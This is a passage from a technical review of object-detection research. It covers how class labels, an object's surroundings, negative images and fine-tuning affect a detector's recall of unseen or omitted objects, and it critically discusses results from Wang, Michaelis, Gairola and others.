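| 398 | 65.2% | 77.2% | 24.3 |
| 432 | 64.2% | 76.1% | 24.0 |

The best set of class names raised AR@100 by only 3.5 points over using no class names. Wang and colleagues recommend around 86 broad classes as a compromise, since annotators can label a "vehicle" faster and more reliably than a particular type of vehicle. They also conclude that very fine classes do some harm, because the detector has to distinguish classes with similar shapes. Their evidence is a one-point drop between 398 and 432 classes, which could be due to chance, since they report no repeated runs.

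Some of the benefit of more labels at 1,000 boxes may come from using a separate regressor for each class to adjust the boxes. In these tests, separate regressors let Faster R-CNN output many versions of the same proposal, while the detector with one label could output only one. Elsewhere in the study, they raised AR@1000 on Open Images by 4.5 points, close to the 5.2-point difference between 1 and 398 labels. They gave no such advantage when the detector was allowed fewer boxes, so they can't explain the gain in AR@100.

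Recent work also suggests that a detector can learn a lot from boxes without class labels. *Reference-based Category Discovery* (2026) trained a one-shot detector on the boxes of some COCO classes without using their labels. The detector reached an AP of 24.9 on the other classes, higher than that of one-shot detectors trained with the labels.

Names matter more in an open-vocabulary detector, which looks for whatever classes the user types in. *WeDetect* (2025) trained such a detector on a mixture of very specific and slightly broader labels. Using only the specific labels lowered AP on rare classes by 1.6 points, and using only the broader ones lowered AP by 2.2 points. This fits Wang and colleagues' preference for a middle level, although the scores depend on both finding objects and naming them correctly.

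### Which classes can stand in for others

Even if names matter little, a detector might still need boxes on many kinds of object. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing all the pictures of one broad class at a time, retraining the detector and measuring its recall on that class. Recall fell sharply for clothing and vehicles but much less for animals and food. They explain that many toys in the dataset are toy animals and that pictures of containers often have food in them, so the detector could still learn what animals and food look like.

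The pictures of vehicles were gone, so training could not have taught the detector to treat labelled vehicles as background. The loss must come mainly from having no examples of vehicles or anything like them, though the training set also became smaller. Class coverage therefore seems to matter even for true unknowns.

Wang and colleagues then looked for what they call prototypical classes, a small set that is enough to train a detector to find everything else. They measured how well one class could replace another. Let AP<sub>*i*</sub>(*j*) be the average precision for class *j* when the detector's boxes for class *i* are used in place of its boxes for *j*. The similarity of the two classes is

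*S*<sub>*ij*</sub> = max( AP<sub>*i*</sub>(*j*) / AP<sub>*j*</sub>(*j*), AP<sub>*j*</sub>(*i*) / AP<sub>*i*</sub>(*i*) ).

Suppose a detector's boxes for "glasses" locate goggles with an AP of 0.36, while its boxes for "goggles" locate them with an AP of 0.40. The ratio of the first AP to the second is 0.9, so a detector trained on glasses hardly needs labelled goggles as well. Wang and colleagues grouped similar classes and kept the most common one from each group. One group contained glasses and goggles, and another contained swimming pools, bathtubs and jacuzzis.

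They used 920,000 pictures and 5.2 million boxes for every set of classes. With 100 classes, AR@100 on the 50 unseen classes was 4.8 points lower than with all 432, and with 200 classes it was 0.4 points lower. Those figures are from the paper's results section, but the abstract gives a drop of 4.3 points for a quarter of the classes, and the introduction gives 0.9 for half of them. The paper doesn't explain the differences, but in both sets of figures, training on about half of the classes worked nearly as well as training on all of them.

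The absolute recall figures are harder to reconcile. The detector trained on all 432 classes reached an AR@100 of 69.4% in one experiment and 64.2% in another. In the experiment on prototypical classes, 200 classes gave 73.2% and 300 gave 75.9%. If 200 classes scored only 0.4 points below the full set, then 300 classes must have scored above it. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore safer than comparisons between experiments.

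There are also reasons to expect a larger loss in practice than in this experiment. The whole training set had 7.96 million boxes, so the 100 chosen classes must account for at least 65% of them, and most of the 332 discarded classes were probably rare. The grouping method also requires boxes for every class, which a developer would want to avoid drawing. Some of the published groups include test classes, such as swimming pool and piano, so information about the test classes may have influenced which 100 classes were chosen.

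A more practical method merges neighbouring classes in the hierarchy, starting with the rarest, and needs only a rough estimate of how common each class is. Its recall was about 3 points lower than the ideal grouping's, but it did better than picking classes at random or taking the most common ones.

Wang and colleagues suggest that about 200 classes might be the right number for Open Images, while Michaelis and colleagues saw no levelling off at 900. The two results are compatible. Drawing a box around a jacuzzi may require only experience with bathtubs, but using a picture of one jacuzzi to recognise another also requires knowing how jacuzzis differ from bathtubs. Wang and colleagues also chose classes that covered as much variety as possible, while Michaelis and colleagues sampled theirs evenly from the whole list.

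Even a long list of labelled categories may cover only part of what a detector should detect. *ECAD* (2026) argues that open-world and open-vocabulary detectors learn a narrow definition of an object from the standard datasets, which mostly label separate "things". If so, labelling another thousand kinds of tool and animal would do little to help detectors find meaningful parts of a scene that annotators don't regard as things.

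### Why RetinaNet found fewer unseen objects

Wang and colleagues chose Faster R-CNN for these experiments after comparing it with RetinaNet on COCO, with 70 classes for training and 10 for testing. RetinaNet's AR@100 was 2.4 points lower than Faster R-CNN's on the training classes and 3.5 points lower on the unseen classes. Wang and colleagues attribute this to RetinaNet's focal loss, which gives extra weight to unlabelled objects that resemble labelled ones.

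That explanation fits their experiment poorly, because they had removed the training pictures that contained the test classes. Annotators had looked for all 80 classes in every COCO picture, so the remaining pictures contained few giraffes or fire hydrants for focal loss to penalise. But they did contain unlabelled objects from outside COCO's list, such as wheelbarrows, and learning to reject those might have made RetinaNet more likely to reject unfamiliar objects in general. Wang and colleagues didn't test this by training RetinaNet with another loss. The difference they wanted to explain is also only 1.1 points, measured on ten classes.

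The explanation fits Michaelis and colleagues' COCO experiment better, because they left the held-out objects in the images. In that experiment, RetinaNet did slightly better than Faster R-CNN on trained classes but worse on held-out ones, with an AP of 18.9 compared with 22.8. But neither study isolates the effect of focal loss.

### When extra classes made no difference

An older experiment seems to contradict the evidence that training on more classes helps. *DeepProposal* (Ghodrati, Diba and colleagues, 2015) trained a program to propose regions using labels for 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 of COCO's classes. With 1,000 proposals per image and an IoU threshold of 0.5, recall on COCO was 56% after training on 5 classes and 59 to 60% after training on more. The paper reports no separate set of held-out classes. If the test covered all of COCO's classes, the program trained on 80 did no better than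 the one trained on 10, even though its training labels included every kind of object in the test.

The program was much simpler than Faster R-CNN. It used a linear classifier, which adds up features with fixed weights, and Ghodrati and colleagues believe this kept it from specialising in particular classes. *What makes for effective detection proposals?* similarly suggests that the proposal methods of the time worked on unfamiliar objects because a weak classifier can learn only coarse properties that most objects share, such as being roundish.

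The features also came from a network already trained to recognise 1,000 classes in ImageNet. Ghodrati and colleagues changed only the classes used to train the final classifier, so even the five-class version benefited from the earlier training on 1,000. The test was also lenient. Selective Search, which groups similar pixels without learning from labelled objects, found 63% of the objects with the same number of proposals. The result shows that a simple classifier needs few classes when its features are good, but it doesn't show that class coverage is unimportant in general.

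Chavali, Agrawal and colleagues (2015), in *Object-Proposal Evaluation Protocol is 'Gameable'*, showed why studies of class coverage need held-out classes. They took 20 ordinary detectors, one for each class labelled in Pascal VOC, and presented their most confident boxes as the output of a general method for proposing objects. On the standard VOC test, these boxes easily beat those from real proposal methods. The first 10 scored as well as the first 50 from EdgeBoxes, a leading method that looks for outlines.

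The fake method won because the test counted only VOC's 20 classes. Plates are not among them, so a good box around a plate did not raise the score and took up a place in the list that could have gone to a chair. Improving a method's score on this test might therefore make it worse at finding objects outside those classes.

Chavali and colleagues then drew boxes around 60 more kinds of object in the VOC images, which roughly doubled the number of labelled objects. All the methods did worse on the new classes, but the fake method dropped the most and lost its lead. It still scored slightly higher than the others when the test combined old and new classes. More complete test labels reduce the problem, but scoring unlisted classes separately makes it much easier to see.

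Chavali and colleagues also proposed measuring how a method's recall changes as it trains on more classes. They trained R-CNN, a predecessor of Faster R-CNN, on between 10 and 60 COCO classes, with 50 examples of each. Its recall improved considerably with more classes, while that of an older method with a simpler model hardly changed. They concluded that R-CNN was learning the features of particular classes.

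The experiment can't establish that, because the test always covered all 60 classes. With 10 training classes, most of the test objects were of unseen types, and with 60, none were. The added classes might have helped R-CNN find only objects of those classes, or they might have helped it find objects in general. Holding out classes, as Michaelis and Wang and their colleagues did, would separate these two possibilities. The number of labelled examples also grew sixfold, which might itself have helped, and keeping that number fixed would remove its effect.

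Chavali and colleagues found no sign that the existing proposal methods of 2015 were biased towards VOC's classes. Many of those methods learned little or nothing from labelled objects. Faster R-CNN and its successors learn from labels throughout the network, so labelling a wider variety of classes can help them more.

### Adding classes in stages

Open-world benchmarks also increase the number of known classes, but the results are less clear. In one test, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, a study from November 2026, divided COCO's 80 classes at random into groups of 20 and trained detectors on one group after another. After each stage, they measured unknown recall on the classes that were still to come:

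| Detector | 20 known classes | 40 known classes | 60 known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandBox | 10.5% | 9.7% | 12.8% |
| OrthogonalDet | 14.4% | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| NEST | 42.5% | 33.1% | 40.9% |

All three detectors found a smaller share of unknown objects with 40 known classes than with 20, and NEST's share was still below its 20-class level with 60. This doesn't refute the earlier studies, because the test changed at every stage. The unknown objects came from 60 classes at first and from 20 at the end, and those 20 may have been harder or easier to find. The new labels at each stage also covered only the latest group of classes, so objects from earlier groups could appear in the new pictures without boxes. A fairer test would keep the same unknown classes throughout and label all the known ones together.

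The same study suggests that a detector may locate many unknown objects without reporting them. Zhang, Gao and colleagues divided the classes differently and examined how a detector trained on 20 classes handled 15,704 unknown objects. The detector had a well-placed box on 67.3% of them when all its candidate boxes were counted, but it had no label for unknown objects and assigned them all to known classes. For example, it labelled 66% of the trucks as cars.

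When the researchers added a "not known" label, most of these objects received it, but so did the background. The detector gave the label with higher confidence to patches of background than to a truck. Because the output was limited to 100 boxes, background took up most of it, and unknown recall was only 0.52%. Reversing the ranking, so that the boxes with the lowest "not known" confidence came first, raised recall to 37.6%. The final NEST detector ranks boxes by predicted fit, much as OLN does, and reached 43.5%.

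The starting point of 0.52% is unusually low, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence about other detectors. But the detector had already located two thirds of the unknown objects after training on only 20 classes. For those objects, labelling more classes could help only by changing how the detector scored and ranked its boxes, and here a new ranking rule achieved much of that without new labels.

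## Experiments that change the surroundings of an object

A detector can miss an object in unusual surroundings even if the object belongs to a listed class and annotators labelled every example of that class in the training images. Suppose a certain blurred appearance is ten times as common among toasters as among other metal boxes. If one in ten metal boxes in kitchens is a toaster, Bayes' rule gives a 53% chance that a box with this appearance in a kitchen is a toaster. If one in a thousand metal boxes on streets is a toaster, the chance for a box with the same appearance on a street is only 1%. With a score threshold of 0.3, a detector that had learned these frequencies would report a toaster in the kitchen and miss an identical one on the street. Relying on the surroundings raises average accuracy as long as new pictures resemble the training pictures.

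Two studies from 2018 showed that changing an object's surroundings can affect how well software recognises it. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut objects of known classes out of one photograph and pasted them into another. Moving a pasted object slightly could change the label a detector gave it, and even the labels of other objects in the picture. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) used pictures from 20 camera traps, which are wildlife cameras triggered by heat or motion. Software trained on pictures from a few locations did poorly at new ones, especially at naming the animals. *SatoyamaCT*, a camera-trap benchmark from September 2026, still describes this drop in accuracy as a central challenge. Neither 2018 study isolates the effect of neighbouring objects, because pasting can leave artificial edges and a new location changes the lighting as well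 as the background.

### Measuring which objects belong together

Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, a study from November 2026, tested whether current models still depend on an object's usual neighbours. They measured how strongly two classes go together with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(*i*, *j*) = ln[ *p*(*i*, *j*) / (*p*(*i*) *p*(*j*)) ] / (−ln *p*(*i*, *j*)).

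Here *p*(*i*) is the share of training images that contain class *i*, and *p*(*i*, *j*) is the share that contain both *i* and *j*. The score is 0 if the classes appear together as often as they would by chance. It is 1 if they always appear together and approaches −1 if they never do.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of 100,000 images contain a toaster, 1,000 contain a microwave and 50 contain both. By chance, we would expect 2 images with both, so the ratio inside the logarithm is 25. The NPMI is ln 25 / −ln 0.0005 = 3.22 / 7.60, or about 0.42. If 12,000 images contain a car and 4 contain both a car and a toaster, compared with 24 expected by chance, the NPMI is about −0.18. Dividing by −ln *p*(*i*, *j*) puts rare and common classes on the same scale.

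Gairola and colleagues computed the scores for pairs of objects from COCO's training images. Toasters and microwaves are a typical pair, and toasters and cars are an atypical one. Toasters and giraffes are among the about 16% of pairs that never appear in the same image.

They then sorted COCO's validation images. For each class, they counted the highest-scoring fifth of eligible partner classes as typical and the lowest-scoring fifth as atypical. A picture of a toaster, for example, went into the typical set if it contained at least one typical partner and no atypical ones, and into the atypical set if it contained at least one atypical partner and no typical ones. After evening out the numbers, they had 465 typical and 389 atypical pictures.

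Every model did worse on the atypical pictures:

| Type of model | Model | Score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with a fixed class list | Co-DINO, ResNet-50 backbone | AP | 9.5 |
| Detector with a fixed class list | Co-DINO, Swin-L backbone | AP | 5.4 |
| Open-vocabulary detector | Grounding DINO | AP | 6.3 |
| Classifier on features learned without labels | DINOv3 | F1 | 8.6 |
| Model that matches images to text | CLIP | AP | 9.5 |
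| Model that matches images to text | OpenCLIP | AP | 11.0 |

Co-DINO descends from DETR. F1 combines precision and recall into one number. LLaVA-OneVision, a language model that accepts images, is from a fifth family and also did worse on the atypical pictures. The last three models in the table only identify what a picture contains, without drawing boxes, so their gaps aren't comparable with the detectors' gaps.

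The size of these gaps is uncertain. The test has few pictures, and 28 of the 64 classes it covers have fewer than three atypical ones. AP also reflects false alarms as well as misses. With standard training, changing the cut-off nearly halved Co-DINO's gap, from 9.2 points when the partner sets were the top and bottom fifths to 4.9 when they were the top and bottom tenths. If unusual partners were the only cause, the gap should have grown as the partners became more unusual. Atypical pictures may also be harder in other ways, for example because their objects are smaller or more hidden. On photographs from Objects365, sorted by that dataset's own statistics, Co-DINO's gap was 4.6 points.

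### The same classes in synthetic scenes

Photographs can't show objects together if they never occur together, so Gairola and colleagues generated STRANGE-Bench, a benchmark of 5,523 scenes. For each scene, a program picks a main object and up to five partners, either all typical or all atypical for that object. In most cases, a language model plans where they go and writes a caption, which an image generator turns into a realistic picture. A segmentation model, SAM3, then finds each object and supplies its bounding box. Further checks remove most scenes that contain unrequested objects. Only 44.6% of the rendered scenes were kept.

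The table gives AP for the two detectors and F1 for a version of DINOv3 that the researchers trained further on COCO. With no partners, "typical" and "atypical" refer to the background alone:

| Partners | Co-DINO, typical | Co-DINO, atypical | Grounding DINO, typical | Grounding DINO, atypical | DINOv3, typical | DINOv3, atypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 87.9 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
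| 1 | 90.5 | 87.0 | 95.0 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 79.2 |
| 2 | 87.3 | 79.0 | 93.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 64.2 |
| 3 | 86.9 | 78.4 | 92.4 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 54.0 |
| 4 | 85.5 | 77.3 | 90.9 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 48.0 |

Unusual neighbouring objects affected performance much more than an unusual background alone, which made little difference. The classifier's performance fell far more than the detectors', perhaps because a classifier labels the whole image while a detector scores separate regions. Grounding DINO's results may overstate its performance, since the researchers also used it to reject scenes in which it detected unwanted objects.

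To check whether the image generator drew objects badly in strange combinations, Gairola and colleagues asked people to list what they saw in an early version of the benchmark. People named 98.3% of the main objects that stood alone and 97.3% of those shown with objects they never appear with in COCO, so the main objects were easy to recognise in both settings. For DINOv3, the figure fell from 98.0% to 67.0%.

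### More pretraining data did not narrow the gap

In two comparisons, the models trained on more images had larger gaps, although billions of images might be expected to include most combinations of objects. OpenCLIP, trained on 2 billion images with text, had a larger gap than CLIP, trained on 400 million, both on photographs (11.0 against 9.5 points) and on the synthetic scenes (14.7 against 10.8). Across three generations of DINO, the training set grew from the ImageNet collection to about 1.7 billion images, and the synthetic gap grew from 19.3 to 21.5 and then 23.9 points. The generations of DINO also differ in how their developers trained them, so the extra data may not have caused the increase.

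Larger models had smaller gaps. Between the smallest and largest models in the comparison, the synthetic gap fell from 16.5 to 11.0 points for OpenCLIP and from 28.1 to 19.8 for DINOv3. These models are all classifiers, but the few results for detectors show the same pattern. Co-DINO's gap on photographs was much smaller with the larger Swin-L backbone than with ResNet-50, and it was 5.7 points when the Swin-L version was first trained on Objects365. A bigger collection of ordinary photographs contains more toasters on streets, but the proportion of toasters that are on streets rather than in kitchens may hardly change.

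### Training on unusual combinations

If the proportions are the problem, changing them should help. Many developers already cut objects out of some training pictures and paste them into others. Ordinary pasting picks the class to paste without regard to what the picture contains. Gairola and colleagues propose a rule that favours unlikely partners, Anchor-Atypicality Sampling (AAS), in which "anchor" means the largest object in the picture and not an anchor box. The probability of pasting class *j* next to an anchor of class *a* is proportional to

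exp(3.5 *A*), where *A* = (1 − NPMI(*a*, *j*)) / 2.

*A* is 1 for pairs that never occur together. With the invented figures above, a car would be added to a picture of a toaster about three times as often as a microwave would, and a giraffe about twelve times as often as a microwave.

The table shows the gap between typical and atypical scenes, in points. The ordinary pasting method here is X-Paste, which uses both real and generated cut-outs. For Grounding DINO, "standard" means the released model before any further training:

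| Model | Photographs: standard | Photographs: pasting | Photographs: pasting with AAS | Synthetic: standard | Synthetic: pasting | Synthetic: pasting with AAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO | 9.2 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 6.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Grounding DINO | 6.3 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| DINOv3 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 22.2 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

The DINOv3 classifier had the largest reductions, 1.6 points on photographs and 23.0 on synthetic scenes. Ordinary pasting had achieved 1.4 and 22.9 of those points. Training with AAS also included 7,805 extra generated scenes of unusual combinations and a final step that averaged two sets of parameters, so the small additional gain may not come from the sampling rule.

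Pasting in general is better evidence about the cause of the gap, because it nearly closed the gap on synthetic scenes without any change to the architecture. Generated cut-outs might have helped by making the models more familiar with generated pictures, but pasting only real objects also reduced Co-DINO's gap from 6.3 to 3.9 points and DINOv3's from 22.2 to 4.3. Pasting also gives a model more examples of each class, which should help in typical scenes as well. Yet with real cut-outs, Co-DINO's AP rose by 4.4 points on atypical scenes and by only 2.0 on typical ones. The usual combinations of objects and surroundings in the training pictures therefore seem to cause much of the gap on synthetic scenes.

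On photographs, no version of pasting reduced either detector's gap by more than 0.7 points. Either pasted objects are a poor substitute for real photographs of unusual scenes, or much of the gap on photographs comes from something other than neighbouring objects.

Removing the surrounding objects worked less well than varying them. Gairola and colleagues took training pictures with exactly two classes, painted over one and trained DINOv3 to name the other. The gap on synthetic scenes fell only from 20.0 to 18.2 points, and the gap on photographs rose from 4.8 to 5.2. They suggest that this training showed the model many objects alone, which did not prepare it for objects in unusual combinations.

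### Unfamiliar objects painted into street scenes

All the objects in these tests belong to COCO's 80 classes, so the results are only indirect evidence about novel objects. A detector trained on those classes has no class score for a wheelbarrow, so the surroundings can't raise or lower one. They might still affect the wheelbarrow's objectness score, for example if most labelled objects in the training pictures stand on roads or tables. LDET's pasted training pictures don't show whether this happens, because they change the negative examples as well as the surroundings. A cleaner test would place the same held-out object among typical and atypical neighbours and count how often a detector boxes it.

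In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used much less familiar objects. They started with 179 pictures from LostAndFound, a collection of street scenes with small obstacles, such as toys, on the road. An image generator painted over the obstacle in each picture with a "hybrid" of up to four random nouns from a dictionary. They repeated this 20 times per picture and discarded the failures, which left 3,539 pictures. In a second procedure, they painted animals and household items onto the roads of another dataset, NuImages.

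The researchers ran four open-vocabulary detectors with five prompts, such as "object" and "obstacle on the street", and a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO. A box counted if its IoU with the object exceeded 0.5 and its score was at least 0.1. Their counts give these miss rates, with a range from the best prompt to the worst:

| Detector | Real obstacles missed | Painted objects missed |
|---|---|---|
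| Grounding DINO | 7–44% | 16–54% |
| OmDet | 8–78% | 20–82% |
| MDETR | 10–42% | 31–43% |
| YOLO-World | 26–95% | 49–99% |
| Faster R-CNN | 79% | 38% |

The wording of the prompt often mattered more than whether the obstacle was real or painted. The low miss rates also came with many extra boxes. In each painted picture, Grounding DINO with its best prompt drew about 14 boxes that didn't match the object, although some of these would have been on real things such as cars.

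Mütze and colleagues made four sets of painted pictures, counted the misses in each scene, and found that misses clustered in particular scenes. The counts per scene for any two sets had a correlation between 0.90 and 0.96, even though the painted objects were different. Their correlation with the misses on real obstacles was weaker, between 0.44 and 0.61.

The objects in each scene had all been in the same place, so the researchers next varied their position. They made 2,000 copies of selected scenes, each with a random object somewhere on the road. Grounding DINO consistently missed objects in some areas and found nearly all of them in others. Scenes that had seemed difficult had areas where detection was easy, and scenes that had seemed easy had areas where it was difficult. When the researchers painted only robots into a NuImages scene, the misses still formed clusters. The blind spots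 differed between scenes, prompts and detectors.

Mütze and colleagues conclude that position matters more than the kind of object. The robot test partly supports this, since position made a difference when the kind of object stayed the same. But they don't report how much results vary between kinds of object at a fixed position, which is needed for the comparison. Changing an object's position also changes other things. All the painted areas were 100 by 130 pixels, so objects far down the road would have been unnaturally large for their distance. Some patches of road may also offer less contrast, which is similar to the problem with the camouflaged animals in COD10K.

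The study also doesn't show that training pictures created the blind spots, because the researchers didn't retrain any detector. Mütze and colleagues plan to add objects in the blind spots to the training pictures, which could test this.

### Pictures with nothing to find

Surroundings can also cause false alarms. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *From COCO to COCO-FP*, collected 3,772 ImageNet pictures, in 50 categories, that contain no objects of COCO's classes. A COCO detector should output nothing for them. Adding these pictures to COCO's 5,000 validation images lowered AP at an IoU of 0.5 for every detector tested:

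| Detector | COCO | COCO-FP | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 63.6 | 60.5 | 3.1 |
| RetinaNet | 60.9 | 56.9 | 4.0 |
| DETR | 63.8 | 59.5 | 4.3 |
| YOLOv9-E | 72.8 | 65.7 | 7.1 |
| RT-DETR | 72.8 | 65.0 | 7.8 |

Adding the pictures to COCO lowered YOLOv9-E's AP, averaged over IoU thresholds, from 55.6 to 50.2. Most of this drop came from confident mistakes. Without the boxes that scored above 0.3 on the added pictures, the AP would have been 54.5.

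The drops overstate how often this happens on ordinary pictures, because Liu and colleagues kept only pictures on which another detector, Co-DETR, had already made a false detection with a score above 0.3, and then chose the highest-scoring cases in each category.

COCO-FP often counts a clearly visible novel object as background clutter. For instance, detectors tend to label dugongs as bears. A detector could therefore improve its COCO-FP score by no longer detecting dugongs at all, and the score would look the same as if the detector had really improved. The benchmark also involves no retraining, so it can't show how adding such pictures to the training set would affect misses.

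In *What Frame-Level Labels Can and Cannot Do for Small-UAV Point Detection* (October 2026), Son, Choi and colleagues retrained a detector with different sets of negative frames, which are frames without drones. The detector marks small drones in thermal video with a point instead of a box, and it learns only from labels for whether each frame contains a drone. They kept all 15,596 frames with drones and ranked the negative frames by difficulty, based on how strongly any spot stood out from its surroundings. One training set used all the negative frames, and six others used only the easiest or hardest 25, 50 or 75%. They repeated frames to keep the number of negatives constant.

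Three models were trained on each of seven sets that differed in their mix of negative frames, starting from different random seeds. The hit rate was how often a model's highest-scoring point fell within 16 pixels of the drone. Its standard deviation was 0.0162 between the seven sets and 0.0169 between seeds within a set, so changing the mix of negative frames affected the hit rate no more than changing the seed did.

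A small effect remains possible. Each set's result is an average over three seeds, so chance alone should produce a standard deviation between sets of only about 0.0169 / √3 = 0.0098. In an analysis of variance, the difference between sets falls just short of significance at the 5% level. The frames differed in contrast, not in whether they contained unlabelled objects of other kinds, so the result is little evidence about false negatives in training.

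The number of different videos mattered much more. The hit rate was 0.531 with about 2,760 labelled frames from 65 videos, but between 0.236 and 0.320 with a similar number of frames from 7 to 11 videos. YOLO26s, an ordinary detector trained on boxes, showed the same pattern, with 0.663 for 65 videos and 0.477 for 8. More videos bring more varied drones as well as backgrounds, and Son and colleagues didn't separate the two. In a further test with helicopters, the hit rate rose from 0.452 with 65 scenes to 0.572 with 250, then fell to 0.490 with 500. The amount of training data also grew in this test, and results differed greatly between the three seeds.

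## Following one detector through training on a narrower dataset

Developers rarely train a detector from scratch. They usually take one already trained on a large, varied dataset such as COCO and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small collection of images from the place where they plan to use it. Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) explain in *RF-DETR* that this is needed because open-vocabulary detectors do well on COCO but often fail on real-world datasets with classes that pretraining rarely includes. On a collection of such datasets, a large version of their fine-tuned detector, RF-DETR, scored 1.2 AP points higher than a small version of the open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO, and ran 20 times as fast.

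In a September 2026 study, researchers compared pretrained detectors with fine-tuned versions of the same detectors to measure how fine-tuning affects the detection of objects left out of the new class list. In every comparison, the fine-tuned detector was better at its new task but worse at locating the omitted objects.

### Counting the objects a detector still covers

The researchers' measure, held-out proposal coverage, considers only objects whose classes were part of the detector's pretraining but are missing from the new class list. An object counts as covered if at least one of the detector's K highest-ranked regions overlaps its labelled box well enough. The label doesn't matter. For an IoU threshold τ, coverage is

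*C*<sub>τ</sub> = (omitted objects whose best region has an IoU of at least τ) / (all omitted objects).

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a COCO detector on pictures of car parts, then tests it on a photograph of a dog, a bench, a sheep and a kite. The table gives the IoU of the best region for each object among the detector's top 300:

| Object | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
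| Dog | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Bench | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Sheep | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Kite | 0.60 | 0.20 |

At a threshold of 0.5, coverage falls 25 points, from 4/4 to 3/4. At 0.7, it falls 50 points, from 3/4 to 1/4. The bench and the sheep still have boxes, but the boxes are looser. The detector may no longer produce a good box for the kite, or it may produce one and rank it below the top 300.

### Four detectors before and after

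The study covers Faster R-CNN, RF-DETR (a descendant of DETR), YOLOX (a one-stage detector) and OWLv2 (an open-vocabulary detector). In *Scaling Open-Vocabulary Object Detection*, Minderer, Gritsenko and Houlsby (2023) trained OWLv2 mostly on machine-made labels for images from the web. The study's three fine-tuning datasets are small, with 247 images each, of which 185 are for training. One shows 22 kinds of object on a tabletop, another shows 22 kinds of car part and damage, and the third shows three kinds of blood cell.

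They measured coverage on 4,877 COCO validation images, using each detector's top 300 regions. These images contain 21,861 labelled objects from classes on none of the new lists, not counting objects smaller than 1,024 pixels in area. The table shows the results of fine-tuning the whole network, averaged over five random seeds:

| Detector | New dataset | Coverage before, IoU 0.5 | Coverage after, IoU 0.5 | Loss at IoU 0.7, in points |
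|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Tabletop | 95.10% | 85.14% | 17.67 |
| Faster R-CNN | Car parts | 95.10% | 78.71% | 30.08 |
| OWLv2 | Tabletop | 97.96% | 78.00% | 52.24 |
| RF-DETR | Tabletop | 98.46% | 97.17% | 5.12 |
| RF-DETR | Car parts | 98.46% | 92.60% | 12.00 |
| YOLOX | Tabletop | 92.09% | 82.34% | 12.87 |
| YOLOX | Car parts | 92.09% | 74.13% | 23.79 |

At an IoU of 0.7, OWLv2's coverage fell from 90.06% to 37.82%. Fine-tuning YOLOX on blood cells caused the largest loss in the study, 63.35 points. Coverage also fell in every run when the researchers repeated the test on images from Pascal VOC and Open Images, so the result doesn't depend on COCO's images.

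Accuracy on the new datasets rose throughout. OWLv2's AP on the tabletop images went from 63.79 to 79.77. The rise means less for the other three detectors, because they needed a new classification layer for the new classes and could identify hardly any of them beforehand.

RF-DETR's losses look small partly because of the size limit. One of its tabletop versions lost 1.73 points on objects above the limit but 13.10 points on objects smaller than 256 pixels in area.

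OWLv2 takes its class names as text, so the researchers could still prompt it with the names of the omitted classes after fine-tuning. Its AP on those objects fell from 55.64 to 7.17, a drop of 87%, while its coverage at an IoU of 0.5 fell by only about a fifth. The detector therefore still produced well-placed boxes for most of the omitted objects but no longer labeled them reliably. The loss of coverage ranged from 9.5 to 33.9% between seeds, so the exact split between missing boxes and wrong labels is uncertain, but AP fell far more than coverage with every seed. AP also fell more than coverage, though by a smaller margin, when the researchers fine-tuned only part of the network.

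### Ranked too low or badly placed

YOLOX produces 8,400 candidate boxes for each image, and the researchers could check all of them. They averaged the loss over three of the fine-tuned versions on each dataset. At an IoU of 0.5, the loss was 10.50 points on the tabletop dataset and 17.82 on car parts when they counted only the top 300 boxes, but 0.82 and 2.36 points when they counted all 8,400. The detector still produced boxes around nearly all the objects it seemed to have lost, but ranked those boxes below the top 300. At an IoU of 0.7, between a third and a half of the loss remained even with all 8,400 boxes, because many of the boxes had moved.

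Faster R-CNN showed a similar pattern. Raising its limit from 300 regions to 3,000 removed about 70% of the loss at an IoU of 0.5 but only about 30% at 0.7.

The researchers separated the two causes more directly by swapping parts of the output. In both detectors, each anchor has the same position before and after fine-tuning, so the researchers could combine the fine-tuned detector's choice of anchors with the pretrained detector's box coordinates for those anchors, and the reverse. At an IoU of 0.5, the changed choice of anchors alone accounted for 60 to 63% of YOLOX's loss and 75 to 82% of Faster R-CNN's. At 0.7, the choice still mattered more for YOLOX, but the changed coordinates mattered more for Faster R-CNN. The split is approximate because some objects disappear only when both have changed and others disappear if either does.

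These results also help explain the difference between architectures. RF-DETR produces only 300 predictions, so a limit of 300 never excludes any of them, but the same limit excludes all but 300 of YOLOX's 8,400 candidates. When all of YOLOX's candidates are counted, its loss at an IoU of 0.5 is smaller than RF-DETR's, so the table may overstate how much more robust RF-DETR is.

### Which classes lost coverage

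The researchers used LVIS's labels to examine 752 classes on none of the new lists. Faster R-CNN, YOLOX and RF-DETR had learned to detect 61 of these during pretraining on COCO. At an IoU of 0.5, fine-tuning lowered coverage of those 61 classes by 2.75 to 9.31 points and raised coverage of the other 691, which the detectors had never learned, by 2.51 to 4.51 points.

Starting coverage may be enough to explain the rise. Suppose that after fine-tuning, a detector misses 10% of the objects it covered before and covers 20% of those it missed. Coverage of a class that starts at 95% falls to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 86.5%, while coverage of a class that starts at 50% rises to 0.50 × 0.9 + 0.50 × 0.2 = 55%. This kind of calculation correctly predicted the direction of change for both groups on all three detectors, but it worked less well when the researchers grouped objects by size.

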